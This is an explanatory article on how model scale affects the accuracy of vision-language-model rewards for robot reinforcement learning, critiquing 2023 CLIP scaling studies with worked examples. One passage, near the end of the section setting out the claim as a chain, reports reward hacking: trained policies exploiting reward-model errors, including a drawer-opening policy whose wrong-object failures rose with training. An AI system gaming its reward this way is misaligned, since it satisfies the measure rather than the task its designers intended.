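# Model Scale and the Accuracy of Vision-Language Rewards

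## How a vision-language model gives a reward, and what "larger" and "accurate" mean

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes both text and images, or video, as input. Given a picture of a robot and a sentence describing what it should be doing, a VLM can produce a number for how well the two match, which can then be used as a reward to train the robot. Early on, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* that larger VLMs are better reward models. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* that larger VLMs gave more accurate rewards, which led to more capable agents. How far this holds in general depends a good deal on what "larger" and "accurate" mean, and researchers use both words in more than one sense.

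### Reward, policy and a robot that should kneel

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At every step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.95, a reward fourteen steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. The rewards are the learning algorithm's only information about what its designer intended, so if the wrong behaviour earns a high reward, the agent learns that behaviour.

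One example is a simulated humanoid with a torso, two arms and two legs, whose policy sets 17 joint torques at every step. The simulator comes with a reward that programmers wrote by hand. According to Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, the robot's documentation page, the reward is 5 points for every step in which the robot stays up, plus 1.25 times its forward speed, minus a penalty for large actions and a very small penalty for strong contact forces. This formula rewards walking. A kneeling robot gets no reward for speed, and by default the episode ends if its torso sinks below a height of 1.0.

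An engineer who wanted the robot to kneel would have to write another formula. When Rocamonde and colleagues judged kneeling by eye, they required the robot to touch the floor with both knees, keep its balance and not kneel in the air. A formula would need a measurement and a weight for each condition, and the engineer would have to start over for the next pose. Baumli and colleagues see the need for a reward function for every goal as the main obstacle to agents that can pursue many goals. Some goals, such as building a house, are hard to express in a simulator's variables, and a real robot has no such variables, only observations. People can instead score each attempt by hand, but Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) write in *RoboReward* that this labour keeps reinforcement learning from wide use on real robots.

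This is why it is appealing to state the goal in plain language. Someone writes "a humanoid robot kneeling". The simulator draws a picture of the robot, the VLM scores how well the picture matches the sentence, and the learning algorithm uses the score as the reward for that step. A VLM used this way is a reward model, which is any model whose output serves as the reward. Rocamonde and colleagues used their VLMs off-the-shelf, meaning as released. Other researchers first give the VLM reward-specific training, fine-tuning it on examples labeled for task progress, success or preference.

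### Two ways to get a score

The 2023 results came from CLIP-style models. Such a model has two separate parts, one that turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector) and one that does the same for a text. Its makers train the two parts together on captioned images, so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors and an image and a stranger's caption do not. The reward is then the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

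R(s) = (t · v(s)) / (‖t‖ ‖v(s)‖)

where t is the vector of the sentence and v(s) the vector of the picture of state s. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the sentence has the vector (0.6, 0.8), a picture with the vector (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a picture with the vector (1, 0) scores 0.6. An agent that receives these scores will drift towards the first picture. The formula sees one frame at a time, so it cannot tell a robot that kneels steadily from one that is passing through a kneeling pose on its way to the ground.

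Baumli and colleagues turned the similarity into a yes-or-no reward. They compared the picture with several goal sentences at once, converted the similarities into probabilities with the softmax function, and gave a reward of 1 only if the probability of the right goal exceeded a threshold. Suppose a picture has similarity 0.30 to "kneeling", 0.25 to "standing" and 0.20 to "sitting". After division by a temperature of 0.05, these become 6, 5 and 4, and the probability of kneeling is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁵ + e⁴), or 0.67. The picture would therefore earn the reward with a threshold of 0.5 but not with 0.7. The probability also depends on which alternatives are listed, and without "standing" it would be 0.88.

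A generative VLM reads images and text and writes text, so you can ask it for a score. Lee and colleagues show the model a video of the whole attempt and ask for a whole number from 1 (no change towards the goal) to 5 (every requirement satisfied). In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024), Ma, Hejna and colleagues shuffle 30 frames and ask for a percentage of completion for each. In *OSCAR* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 receives 32 frames in order and returns a success flag, a progress score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. On 100 real robot clips, half of them successes, the flag agreed with the human label 78 times.

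The other way to use a generative VLM does without the written number. Before it writes a word, the model computes a probability for every word or word-piece (token) that could come next. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, give the model the video so far and the statement that the video completes the task, ask whether the statement is true, and read off the probability of the token "True":

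rₜ = log p("True" | video up to time t, instruction)

If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.5 to 0.95 as the robot kneels down, the reward rises from −3.0 to −0.7 to −0.05. The model never has to produce a well-calibrated number in text, and Chen and colleagues believe open models go wrong when they have to do that.

### Five things that "larger" can mean

In the plainest sense, a larger model is one with more parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. Baumli and colleagues used CLIP-style models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Generative VLMs usually include the number in their names. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, has about 8 billion.

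A model may also be larger in its training data or in its training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train it. Compute grows with the number of parameters and the number of examples processed, including repeats. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) varied model size, dataset size and the number of examples processed separately, which is unusual. They trained CLIP-style models of several sizes on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion image–text pairs, for 3, 13 or 34 billion examples processed. Increasing only one of these often did not help. When the dataset grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, their two smaller architectures got no better or got worse at the two shorter training lengths, and improved clearly only at the longest. A mid-sized model gained from longer training on 2 billion pairs, but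 gained almost nothing from it on 400 million.

The source of the training data mattered as much as its amount. OpenAI's original CLIP and a model by Cherti and colleagues share one architecture, and they score 75.5% and 75.2% on ImageNet, a test of naming what a picture shows. They score 61.1% and 71.1% at finding the image that belongs to a caption. Cherti and colleagues also fitted a power law, E = βCᵅ, to the error E as a function of compute C. For ImageNet, the exponent α was −0.16 for OpenAI's models and −0.11 for theirs, so ten times the compute cuts the error by about 31% in OpenAI's family and 22% in theirs. For caption matching, the error fell faster in their family. CLIP-style models therefore have no single rate of improvement with scale, and none of these tests measures a reward. Only direct measurement can show whether a score for "kneeling" improves like object naming or like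 caption matching.

People sometimes use "larger" loosely to mean "newer". A new generation of a model usually has a different architecture, training data and training method, along with any change in size. Lee and colleagues compared 22 VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 4 billion. A difference between those two could come from the extra billion parameters or from the new generation. Companies have not published parameter counts for closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there is little evidence of their size beyond names like "mini".

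In the last sense of "larger", the model and its parameters stay the same, but each judgement uses more computation. The model may be given more frames, reason longer before answering, or answer several times. In *AVIS* (2026), a VLM samples several independent chains of reasoning for one question, and the majority answer is used. The GPT-5 judge in *OSCAR* ran at high reasoning effort. Ma and colleagues put worked examples into the prompt. On 250 hard two-armed tasks, one example raised the median value-order correlation, their accuracy measure (explained below), from 0.12 to 0.37.

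Most studies of VLM rewards change several of these at once. The four models of Rocamonde and colleagues differ in parameters and compute, and the smallest was trained on OpenAI's own data while the other three were trained on the public LAION collection. The models of Baumli and colleagues belong to two different families of image encoder. Pairs from one family and generation come closest to isolating size, such as the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL used by Lee and colleagues, or the 8- and 32-billion versions used by Chen and colleagues. Even in these pairs, compute grows with parameters, because each training example takes more arithmetic in a bigger network. This is acceptable for deciding whether to switch to next year's model, which will combine all these changes anyway, but it makes it hard to tell whether a bigger network alone would fix a particular error.

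### How to measure the accuracy of a reward

Every measure of accuracy compares the reward with a ground truth, an independent record of whether the robot did the task. In a simulator, this record can come from the positions and contacts of the objects. For the kneeling task, one of the authors created it by labelling images as kneeling or not.

Judging a reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does can mislead, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. The policy may behave badly because the learning algorithm failed to optimize a good reward, or behave well because a bad reward's errors happened not to matter in the test. For example, suppose the designer prefers kneeling to standing and standing to lying in a heap, while the reward model also ranks kneeling first but puts lying in a heap above standing. A robot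 trained on this reward kneels, as the designer wants, but where it cannot kneel, it lies in a heap instead of standing.

**EPIC distance.** For this reason Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance between the reward functions themselves. Some changes to a reward leave the best policy as it was: one can multiply the reward by a positive constant, or add a "shaping" term that pays for entering a state and charges the same, suitably discounted, for leaving it. The EPIC distance (for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) first cancels such terms and then takes the correlation ρ between what remains of the two rewards. Where the true reward is simply 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, and the VLM's score also depends only on the state reached, the cancelling step changes nothing that affects the correlation, and the distance is

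D = √(1 − ρ) / √2

It runs from 0, for equivalent rewards, to 1, for exactly opposed ones. A correlation of 0.2 gives √0.8 / √2 = 0.63, a correlation of 0.6 gives 0.45, and a score unrelated to the task gives 0.71. Rocamonde and colleagues show that with yes-or-no labels the correlation has a simple form:

ρ = (spread of labels / spread of scores) × (mean score of goal states − mean score of other states)

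with "spread" standing for the standard deviation. Say half of the frames show kneeling, so that the labels have a spread of 0.5, and the model's scores have a spread of 0.02. If kneeling frames score 0.008 higher on average than the others, ρ is 0.2. If they score 0.024 higher, ρ is 0.6. So for a task like this the EPIC distance measures how well the model separates kneeling from everything else.

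The correlation and the distance both depend on which frames one collects. If only one frame in ten shows kneeling, the correlation for the model with ρ = 0.6 drops to 0.41 and its distance rises from 0.45 to 0.54, even though the model treats each kind of frame exactly as before. Distances from different collections are therefore hard to compare.

Gleave and colleagues also proved an upper limit, proportional to the distance, on how much true reward an agent can lose by training on the wrong function. The limit is too loose to help at the distances in these examples. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of at most 1 per step, an agent can lose no more than 20 in discounted reward anyway. If half the frames show kneeling, then even with the most favourable constants the limit drops below 20 only when D is below about 0.09 (a correlation above 0.98). *STARC* (2023) raises the more basic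 objection that two rewards can rank all policies identically and still have an EPIC distance above 0. The measure is best read as a useful correlation that guarantees rather little.

**Mean absolute error (MAE)** is the average gap between the predicted and the true progress score, so lower is better. If four attempts deserve 5, 1, 3 and 4 and the model gives them 4, 1, 5 and 4, the gaps are 1, 0, 2 and 0, and the MAE is 0.75. A useful baseline on the 1-to-5 scale is a model that always answers 3. If the true labels are spread evenly, its gaps are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and its MAE is 1.2. It would be worthless as a reward because every attempt would earn the same. A model that marks every attempt one level too low, but never below 1, has an MAE of 0.8 on the same labels. That is not much better, yet the model puts nearly all attempts in the right order. Some studies compute MAE on a 0-to-1 scale,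 where an error of 0.2 is equivalent to 0.8 on the 1-to-5 scale.

For yes-or-no rewards, **precision** is the share of rewarded cases that were real successes, and **recall** is the share of real successes that were rewarded. If 40 of 100 frames show kneeling and the model rewards 50 frames, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 0.60 and its recall is 0.75. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, and Baumli and colleagues plot this curve for each model. Low precision seems more harmful for training because it rewards the agent for failing. Ma and colleagues tested a VLM success detector with a recall of 0.73 and a precision of 0.33, so about two of every three attempts it accepted were failures. Policies trained to imitate the accepted attempts often performed worse than policies trained on all attempts.

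**Value-order correlation (VOC)** is a measure Ma and colleagues introduced for models that estimate progress frame by frame. The frames of a video of a successful attempt are ranked by predicted progress, and that ranking is correlated with their true order in time. The result lies between −1 and 1. Predictions of 10, 30, 20, 60 and 90 for five successive frames have one neighbouring pair the wrong way round and score 0.9. The measure is popular because it needs no labels, but it covers only order in time. A model that gave steadily rising numbers for any video would score a perfect 1, and Ma and colleagues found that VLMs do much the same when the frames arrive unshuffled. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that a high VOC does not show that the model has taken the instruction into account. The measure also suits some tasks badly, such as stirring, or kneeling once the robot is down and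 holding still, because their frames have no unique order.

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two failures score 0.5 and 0.1, the success has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. As *Dream2Reward* (2026) notes, only the ranking counts, so a model that separates success from failure only slightly can have as high an AUROC as one that separates them widely. AUROC also depends on which failures are in the sample. A robot that never bends its knees is easy to tell from a kneeling one, and enough failures of that kind will produce a high AUROC even if the model cannot tell kneeling from squatting.

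### The claim as a chain

The proposition that scale improves VLM rewards has four parts, and each can be false while the others are true.

1. Larger models give rewards that match the ground truth better.
2. Rewards that match the ground truth better train better policies.
3. The trend will continue in future models.
4. The match survives optimization, that is, it still holds for the behaviour of an agent that has trained against the reward.

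Baumli and colleagues claim in a single sentence that larger models give more accurate rewards and that more accurate rewards produce better agents, and they tested both claims with the same models. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. For example, in three simulated manipulation tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained on it. Their reward models were mostly the same network at successive stages of fine-tuning, so the correlation supports the second claim but is not evidence for or against the first.

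Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger and more capable VLMs to overcome most of the limitations they had encountered. This was a forecast that the trend would continue, based on four models and one task.

The measures above use a fixed collection of attempts, but training changes the attempts, so they don't show whether the match survives training. A policy can raise its reward by doing the task or by exploiting the reward model's errors, which is called reward exploitation or reward hacking. The better the policy searches for reward, the more likely it is to find such errors. Baumli and colleagues saw no reward exploitation within their training budget, and Rocamonde and colleagues left robustness under this pressure to future work. A later paper, *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), shows how an accuracy score can miss the problem. It trained a robot policy to open the middle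 one of several drawers. On the untrained policy's attempts, the reward model had a respectable overall AUROC of 0.850, but only 0.539 between successes and wrong-object failures, in which the robot performs the requested action on the wrong object (here, another drawer). With training, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9.

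## The original evidence from CLIP-style models

In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP-style models on a single task, the kneeling humanoid, and Baumli and colleagues compared several on household tasks in a simulated home. Both teams reported that larger models gave more accurate rewards, and for CLIP-style models this is probably true. It is far less clear how much of the improvement comes from size, because neither team changed size alone, and several choices in the kneeling experiment could have made the largest model look better than it is.

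### Four models and a kneeling robot

For each of the four models, Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid with the cosine as its only reward.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Examples processed | Kneeling success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 102 million | OpenAI's private collection, 400 million pairs | 13 billion | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 428 million | LAION-2B, 2.3 billion pairs | 34 billion | 0% |
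| ViT-H-14 | 986 million | LAION-2B | 34 billion | 0% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 2.54 billion | LAION-2B | 32 billion, then fine-tuning | 100% |

ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches (here 14 pixels wide), and L, H and G stand for large, huge and giant. RN50 is a ResNet, an older, convolutional design. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the original CLIP models on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. The other three models come from OpenCLIP, an open-source project. Beaumont (2022) announced ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14 in *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP*, and Wortsman (2023) announced the giant model in *REACHING 80% ZERO-SHOT ACCURACY WITH OPENCLIP*. All three were trained on LAION-2B, the English part of the public LAION-5B collection.

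The robot practised for 10 million steps, in attempts of 100 steps, and the software saved a copy of the policy every 128,000 steps. Rocamonde and colleagues then judged the copy with the highest VLM reward. One of them watched 100 attempts, recorded whether the robot knelt for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps in each, and counted an attempt as a success if the robot knelt for at least 50. By this measure, the robot never learned to kneel with rewards from the three smaller models, but always did with rewards from the largest.

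They also measured the rewards directly by computing the EPIC distance between each model's scores and an author's labels of "kneeling" or "not kneeling" on a fixed set of pictures. The distance fell with every increase in model size. They describe the fall as close to log-linear, meaning that each doubling in size lowers the distance by about the same amount, but they show the distances only in a plot. The larger models' scores for kneeling and non-kneeling pictures also overlapped less. The reward therefore improved gradually, while the success rate jumped from 0% to 100% between one model size and the next, a pattern they consider common in large models.

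### What could tilt the kneeling result

Rocamonde and colleagues used just two random seeds per model in the size comparison, meaning two training runs that differ only in their random choices. If ViT-H-14's reward taught kneeling in one run out of three, both runs would still fail with a probability of (2/3)², or 44%. The 100 attempts do not reduce this uncertainty, because they come from the same one or two policies. If all three smaller models had this one-in-three success rate, all six runs would fail with a probability of about 9%. So the smaller models as a group are very likely worse than the largest one, but ViT-H-14 alone might well succeed occasionally, and the true curve could be less abrupt than the table suggests.

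The training settings may have favoured the largest model. Rocamonde and colleagues tuned them in preliminary experiments on kneeling and kept them for every humanoid experiment, but they do not say which CLIP model supplied the reward during tuning. If it was the largest, the settings suit the range and shape of its scores, and a smaller model might have succeeded with, say, a different learning rate. The rule for choosing a policy may also have favoured the largest model. A run of 10 million steps leaves 78 saved copies of the policy, and the rater judged only the one with the highest VLM reward. If a robot trained with ViT-H-14 knelt for a while and then found another pose with a higher score, the rater never saw the kneeling copy. An engineer without a ground truth would have to choose the same way, so this is a realistic test of a reward model, but it can fail a model whose reward did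 teach kneeling at some point in training.

Having an author as the only rater matters less than it may seem. Rocamonde and colleagues call their protocol very basic and possibly biased. A rater who expects larger models to win may be lenient with those models' borderline attempts, which would exaggerate the trend. But leniency can hardly turn a 0% success rate into 100%, and the team put videos of the trained robots online. The problem is smaller still for the EPIC distances. All four models were compared against the same labels, so random labelling mistakes would lower every model's correlation by the same factor and shrink the differences between models.

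A more serious concern is that Rocamonde and colleagues took the labelled pictures from the saved policies of one training run, the best run of the largest model. This could bias the distances in either direction. Training pushed up ViT-bigG-14's own score, and the run ended with a robot that knelt. High scores from ViT-bigG-14 and labels of "kneeling" will therefore tend to appear together, since both become more common as training goes on. No such process tied the smaller models' scores to the labels, so the pictures may make the largest model look more accurate than it is. On the other hand, they may also leave out the smaller models' worst mistakes. For example, if ViT-H-14 gave its highest score to a robot sitting on the floor with its legs to one side, a robot trained on ViT-H-14 would learn that pose. A robot trained on ViT-bigG-14 might never take it, and then no picture in the set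 would show ViT-H-14's mistake. Pictures from training runs with all four models would have removed most of this doubt.

RN50 differs from the other three models in architecture, training data and the number of examples processed, as well as size, so the step from RN50 to ViT-L-14 is almost no evidence about the effect of size. Without RN50, the remaining three models would come out in order of size one time in six even if size had no effect, compared with one time in 24 for all four.

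These three models share their data and general design, but the largest was trained differently. Wortsman explains that its developers hid half of the image patches during the main phase of training to save computation. They also doubled the number of examples per training step, to 160,000. After the main phase, the network classified 79.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 78.0% for ViT-H-14. The developers then ran three short rounds of fine-tuning on whole images, one of them on a subset with high scores for aesthetic quality, and averaged the resulting networks, which raised the accuracy to 80.1%. About half of the lead over ViT-H-14 thus appeared after the main phase. Some of that gain only made up for the hidden patches, but the best single network reached 79.5%, and averaging added the rest. Averaging would presumably have helped ViT-H-14 as well. Insofar as the kneeling reward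 gained from these extra steps, the comparison overstates the effect of size.

The phrase "log-linear in the size" can also mislead, because the plot behind it has training compute on its horizontal axis, not the number of parameters. This makes little difference among the three OpenCLIP models. From one to the next, parameters grow 2.3-fold and then 2.6-fold, while compute grows 2.2-fold and then roughly twofold, allowing for the hidden patches and the fine-tuning. RN50, however, is much further from the others in compute than in parameters, because its network does less arithmetic per example and it was trained on fewer examples. The trend across all four models therefore cannot be equally close to log-linear on both axes.

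Rocamonde and colleagues did not include a fifth model, ViT-g/14 (with a small g), which could have helped to separate the effect of parameters from that of compute. Beaumont announced it alongside ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, but it had gone through only about a third as many passes over the data. It has 1.37 billion parameters, some 40% more than ViT-H-14, but its training took about 40% less compute. ViT-g/14 should therefore do better than ViT-H-14 at kneeling if the quality of the reward depends on parameters, and worse if it depends on compute. The comparison also leaves out the largest CLIP-style models of its day. In March 2023 Sun, Fang and colleagues (2023) described one with 5.0 billion parameters, twice as many as ViT-bigG-14, that reached 82.0% on ImageNet after only 9 billion examples.

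Rocamonde and colleagues compared model sizes only on kneeling, which probably shows a larger gap than most tasks. They write in their introduction that only the largest model could teach the robot to kneel, raise its arms, do the splits or sit in the lotus position. The success rate can show a gap only where the largest model succeeds, and it never succeeded on two of the eight poses they tried. A smaller model may do just as well on an easy pose, and standing up would have been a good one to test.

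### The same model with a different picture or formula

Whether the robot knelt depended on the scene and camera as well as the reward model's size. Using the same reward model throughout, Rocamonde and colleagues got a success rate of 36% with the simulator's original scene and camera. The rate rose to 91% when they gave the robot and the background more realistic colours, and to 100% when they also fixed the camera in place, pointing slightly down at the robot. The size comparison evidently used the improved scene. In the original scene, its last entry would presumably have been 36% instead of 100%.

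Their experiments on MountainCar, a much simpler task, support the same conclusion. A car has to reach the top of a hill, and the scene is usually a bare line drawing. With that drawing, the CLIP reward was highest in about the right place, but it rose and fell so irregularly on the way up the hill that no agent learned the task. With a realistic mountain and car, agents reached the top every time under most of the settings the researchers tried. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP scores work better on pictures that resemble photographs, because those are closer to what the models learned from. If this is right, a more realistic picture can partly substitute for a larger model. The small models might do better at kneeling in a still more realistic scene, in which case the model size needed would depend on the scene as much as on the task.

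A change in the formula can also make up for some of the missing size. The cosine depends on everything in the picture, including details that have nothing to do with the goal. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore tried what they call goal-baseline regularization. One writes a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, here "a humanoid robot", and gives more weight to the difference between the two sentences:

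R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

The vectors s and g represent the picture and the goal sentence, both scaled to length 1, and proj(s) is the point closest to s on the line through g and the baseline vector. The number α ranges from 0, where the formula gives the ordinary cosine between s and g, to 1, where only the position of s along the line affects the result.

Suppose each vector has three entries and the third encodes the background. The goal, kneeling, is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the baseline is (0.8, 0.6, 0). A robot kneeling in front of an unusual background has the vector (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), and a robot standing in front of a plain one has (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their cosines with the goal are 0.80 and 0.96, so standing gets a higher reward than kneeling. Setting α to 1 projects both vectors onto the line through the baseline and the goal, which removes the background. The kneeling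 vector moves to (0.62, 0.78, 0) and scores 0.9996, while the standing one stays at 0.96, so kneeling now correctly gets the higher reward. In practice, nobody can be sure that the line captures everything relevant, and intermediate values of α mostly worked better than 0 or 1.

On the kneeling pictures, regularization reduced the EPIC distance for all four models, and it helped the small ones more. Small models therefore do worse partly because they are more sensitive to irrelevant detail, and adding a second sentence reduces that sensitivity with almost no extra effort. The plot of distance against compute leaves regularization off, so an engineer using a small model with regularization could expect a somewhat smaller gap than the plot shows. But regularization did not help with the poses that agents had failed to learn from the largest model's rewards.

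### Many goals in a simulated home

Baumli and colleagues at Google DeepMind used quite different tasks. In Playhouse, a simulated home with a new layout each time, an agent with a first-person view has to find an object, lift it, or put it down next to another. The agent reads its goal as text. The team trains it on one set of goals and tests it on new ones. The simulator supplies the ground truth, so no human raters are involved.

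In symbols, the softmax-and-threshold reward described earlier is as follows, with f for the picture's vector, g for the vector of the goal and g′ for that of each candidate in turn, including the goal itself:

p = exp(f · g / τ) / Σ exp(f · g′ / τ), and the reward is 1 if p > β

τ is the temperature and β the threshold. An invented example with three goals shows how a better VLM improves such a reward. An agent is supposed to lift the mug, and the other two candidates are lifting the book and lifting the ball. In one picture it holds the mug, and in another it holds the book while standing close to the mug. The temperature is 0.02.

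| Model and picture | Similarity to mug, book, ball | Probability of "mug" |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, holding the mug | 0.26, 0.25, 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Weaker model, holding the book | 0.25, 0.24, 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Stronger model, holding the mug | 0.28, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Stronger model, holding the book | 0.23, 0.27, 0.20 | 0.12 |

With the weaker model, no threshold rewards the success without also rewarding the failure. At 0.5 both pictures earn the reward, at 0.58 only the failure does, and at 0.7 neither does. With the stronger model, any threshold from 0.12 to 0.93 rewards only the success. A better model therefore has a higher precision-recall curve.

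If an unfamiliar scene lowers all three similarities by 0.05, every term in the fraction shrinks by the same factor and the probability stays the same. The same shift would lower the plain cosine reward that trained the humanoid by 0.05. Comparing candidate goals therefore serves part of the same purpose as the baseline sentence. It requires a list of plausible alternatives, which Baumli and colleagues took from goals they knew to be achievable in the simulator.

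In this set-up, an episode ends as soon as the reward is 1. An agent wrongly rewarded for holding the book therefore loses the rest of the episode, in which it might have found the mug.

Baumli and colleagues then varied the size of the VLM from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Some of the models encoded images with an NFNet (a convolutional network) and others with a Swin transformer, and all of them encoded text with BERT, an older language model. On a fixed collection of Playhouse recordings, the larger models had better precision-recall curves. Agents trained on rewards from the more accurate models also earned higher ground-truth returns on the held-out goals.

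Most of the objections to the kneeling result do not apply to this experiment, which covers many goals, needs no human judgement, and evaluates the agents on goals that were not used in training. It is harder to assess in other respects because the paper is short. Baumli and colleagues do not state how many training runs each curve is based on, what data each CLIP model was trained on, or where the fixed recordings came from. They also do not say whether they chose the threshold separately for each model. A single threshold could suit some models better than others, which would distort the agents' returns but not the precision-recall curves. It is also unclear what they counted as size, since they give the range as the size of the VLM but in their conclusion attribute the trend to the number of parameters in the image encoder. Some of the difference between a small and a large model may also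 come from the change of encoder family.

They too found that a factor other than size, the wording of the goal, made a large difference. In a second environment, an emulated Android phone on which the agent has to open apps, they compared four wordings. "Screenshot of [the app] on Android" produced better agents than the plain command to open the app. They attribute this to captions on the internet, which describe what a picture shows and seldom give orders. They did not vary model size in this environment, so the two effects cannot be compared.

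### Why the trend is still credible

The two experiments have few weaknesses in common. They come from different teams and use different simulators, reward formulas, learning algorithms and encoders, and one relies on human labels while the other uses the simulator's own records. A lenient rater, a lucky pair of seeds or a biased set of pictures could explain the kneeling result, but none of these would also make the larger models do better in Playhouse. In both experiments, however, architecture or training changed along with model size. The best evidence for separating these effects comes from work unrelated to rewards.

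Cherti and colleagues trained CLIP models of different sizes on LAION-2B, using 34 billion examples for each. Accuracy on ImageNet was 70.2% for a model with 150 million parameters, 75.2% for ViT-L/14 and 78.0% for ViT-H/14. On finding the image that matches a caption, which is closer to what a reward model does, the same models scored 67.7%, 71.1% and 73.4%. Chance cannot account for differences of this size, since one of their small models, trained twice with identical settings, scored 63.3% and 63.7% on ImageNet. So with the data fixed, larger CLIP-style models match images and text better, and some of this improvement probably carries over to rewards based on that matching.

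The same experiments also show that accuracy depends on more than parameter count. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have almost the same number of parameters, 151 and 150 million, but ViT-B/16 cuts the image into patches half as wide and does nearly three times as much arithmetic per example. That alone raised ImageNet accuracy from 66.5% to 70.2%, a gain more than half as large as the one from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, which has nearly three times as many parameters. The undertrained ViT-g/14 scored 76.7%, below the smaller ViT-H/14. A larger network with too little training can therefore be worse at naming objects than a smaller one, and there is no obvious reason why a reward for kneeling should be different.

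Not every skill improved with size. Cherti and colleagues tested their models on 35 sets of images, several of which test distance or orientation. When the models had to choose among four options for the distance to the nearest vehicle, accuracy fell from 27% for ViT-B/32 to 11% for ViT-H/14, well below the 25% expected from guessing. On the viewing angle of a toy, with 18 options, every model scored between 5.5% and 5.9%, and guessing gives 5.6%. Results were similar for the height from which the camera views the toy. These questions are further from ordinary captions than "kneeling" is, because people seldom write distances in metres or angles in degrees under their photographs. But many robot tasks depend on this kind of information, such as whether a gripper is above a cup or next to it. A trend measured on kneeling and on lifting household objects may not extend to those tasks.

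Some evidence from robot arms supports this caution. Shortly before the two size experiments, Adeniji, Xie and colleagues plotted the scores of three off-the-shelf models during expert demonstrations in a simulator (*Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). A useful reward should rise as the expert nears the goal, but these scores were very noisy and did not rise smoothly. The team judged that an agent trained directly on them was unlikely to reach a stable solution. They used the scores only to encourage varied behaviour in the first phase of training, then switched to a reward written by hand.

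Adeniji and colleagues compared two models of different sizes on the task of picking up a cup. They ran the first phase once with scores from CLIP's ViT-B/32 and once with scores from R3M, which has a much smaller image encoder and was trained on videos of people doing everyday activities. The agents that started with R3M did consistently well afterwards, and those that started with CLIP did reasonably well. This comparison does not measure the effect of size, because it covers a single task and the reward formulas also differed. Still, the smaller encoder did at least as well, probably because R3M had learned from video how an action unfolds over time, while CLIP was trained on still photographs.

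## Why accuracy can rise smoothly while policy success jumps

In the kneeling experiment, the rewards improved gradually with model size, while the success rate jumped from 0% to 100% at the largest model. Rocamonde and colleagues found the gradual improvement predictable, but thought the exact size at which an agent starts to succeed was hard to predict. The most likely reason for the difference is that an accuracy measure averages over many pictures, while training pushes the policy toward whatever pose scores highest.

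### The goal has to beat its best rival

Suppose a robot can hold three poses: standing, crouching and kneeling. Of the 100 pictures in a test set, 48 show it standing, 2 crouching and 50 kneeling. Each of three hypothetical reward models gives all pictures of the same pose the same score.

| Model | Standing | Crouching | Kneeling | Correlation with labels | EPIC distance | Highest-scoring pose |
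|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.255 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.37 | Crouching |
| Small | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.16 | Crouching |
| Large | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.12 | Kneeling |

The small model is much better than the tiny one at telling standing from kneeling, and its correlation is far higher. But a robot trained on either of them will crouch, because crouching gets the highest reward. Between the small and the large model, only the score for crouching changes, by 0.02. This affects two pictures in a hundred, so the correlation barely moves, but kneeling now gets the highest reward. All of the improvement in behaviour comes between the small and the large model, although someone who saw only the correlations would expect most of it between the tiny and the small.

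In an appendix, Rocamonde and colleagues write that for a yes-or-no goal, the quality of the best policy under the CLIP reward depends entirely on this correlation. The example shows that this claim is too strong, because the small model has a correlation of 0.95 and yet the best policy under its reward never kneels. A positive correlation means only that goal pictures score higher on average than the rest, and a single rare pose that scores higher than the goal pictures is enough to lead the policy away from the goal.

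A narrow lead for kneeling may not be enough either, because the robot has to get there from another pose. Suppose a robot trained with the large model is already crouching, which scores 0.25, while kneeling scores 0.26 and the movements between them score 0.20, like standing. With the discount factor of 0.95 used for the humanoid, staying in the crouch gives a total discounted reward of 0.25 / 0.05 = 5. Spending k steps in between and then staying on its knees gives 4 + 1.2 × 0.95ᵏ, which exceeds 5 only if k is at most 3. If kneeling scored 0.28 instead, the robot could spend up to nine steps in between and still get more than 5. A better reward model can therefore still help after kneeling has become the highest-scoring pose, by widening the margin.

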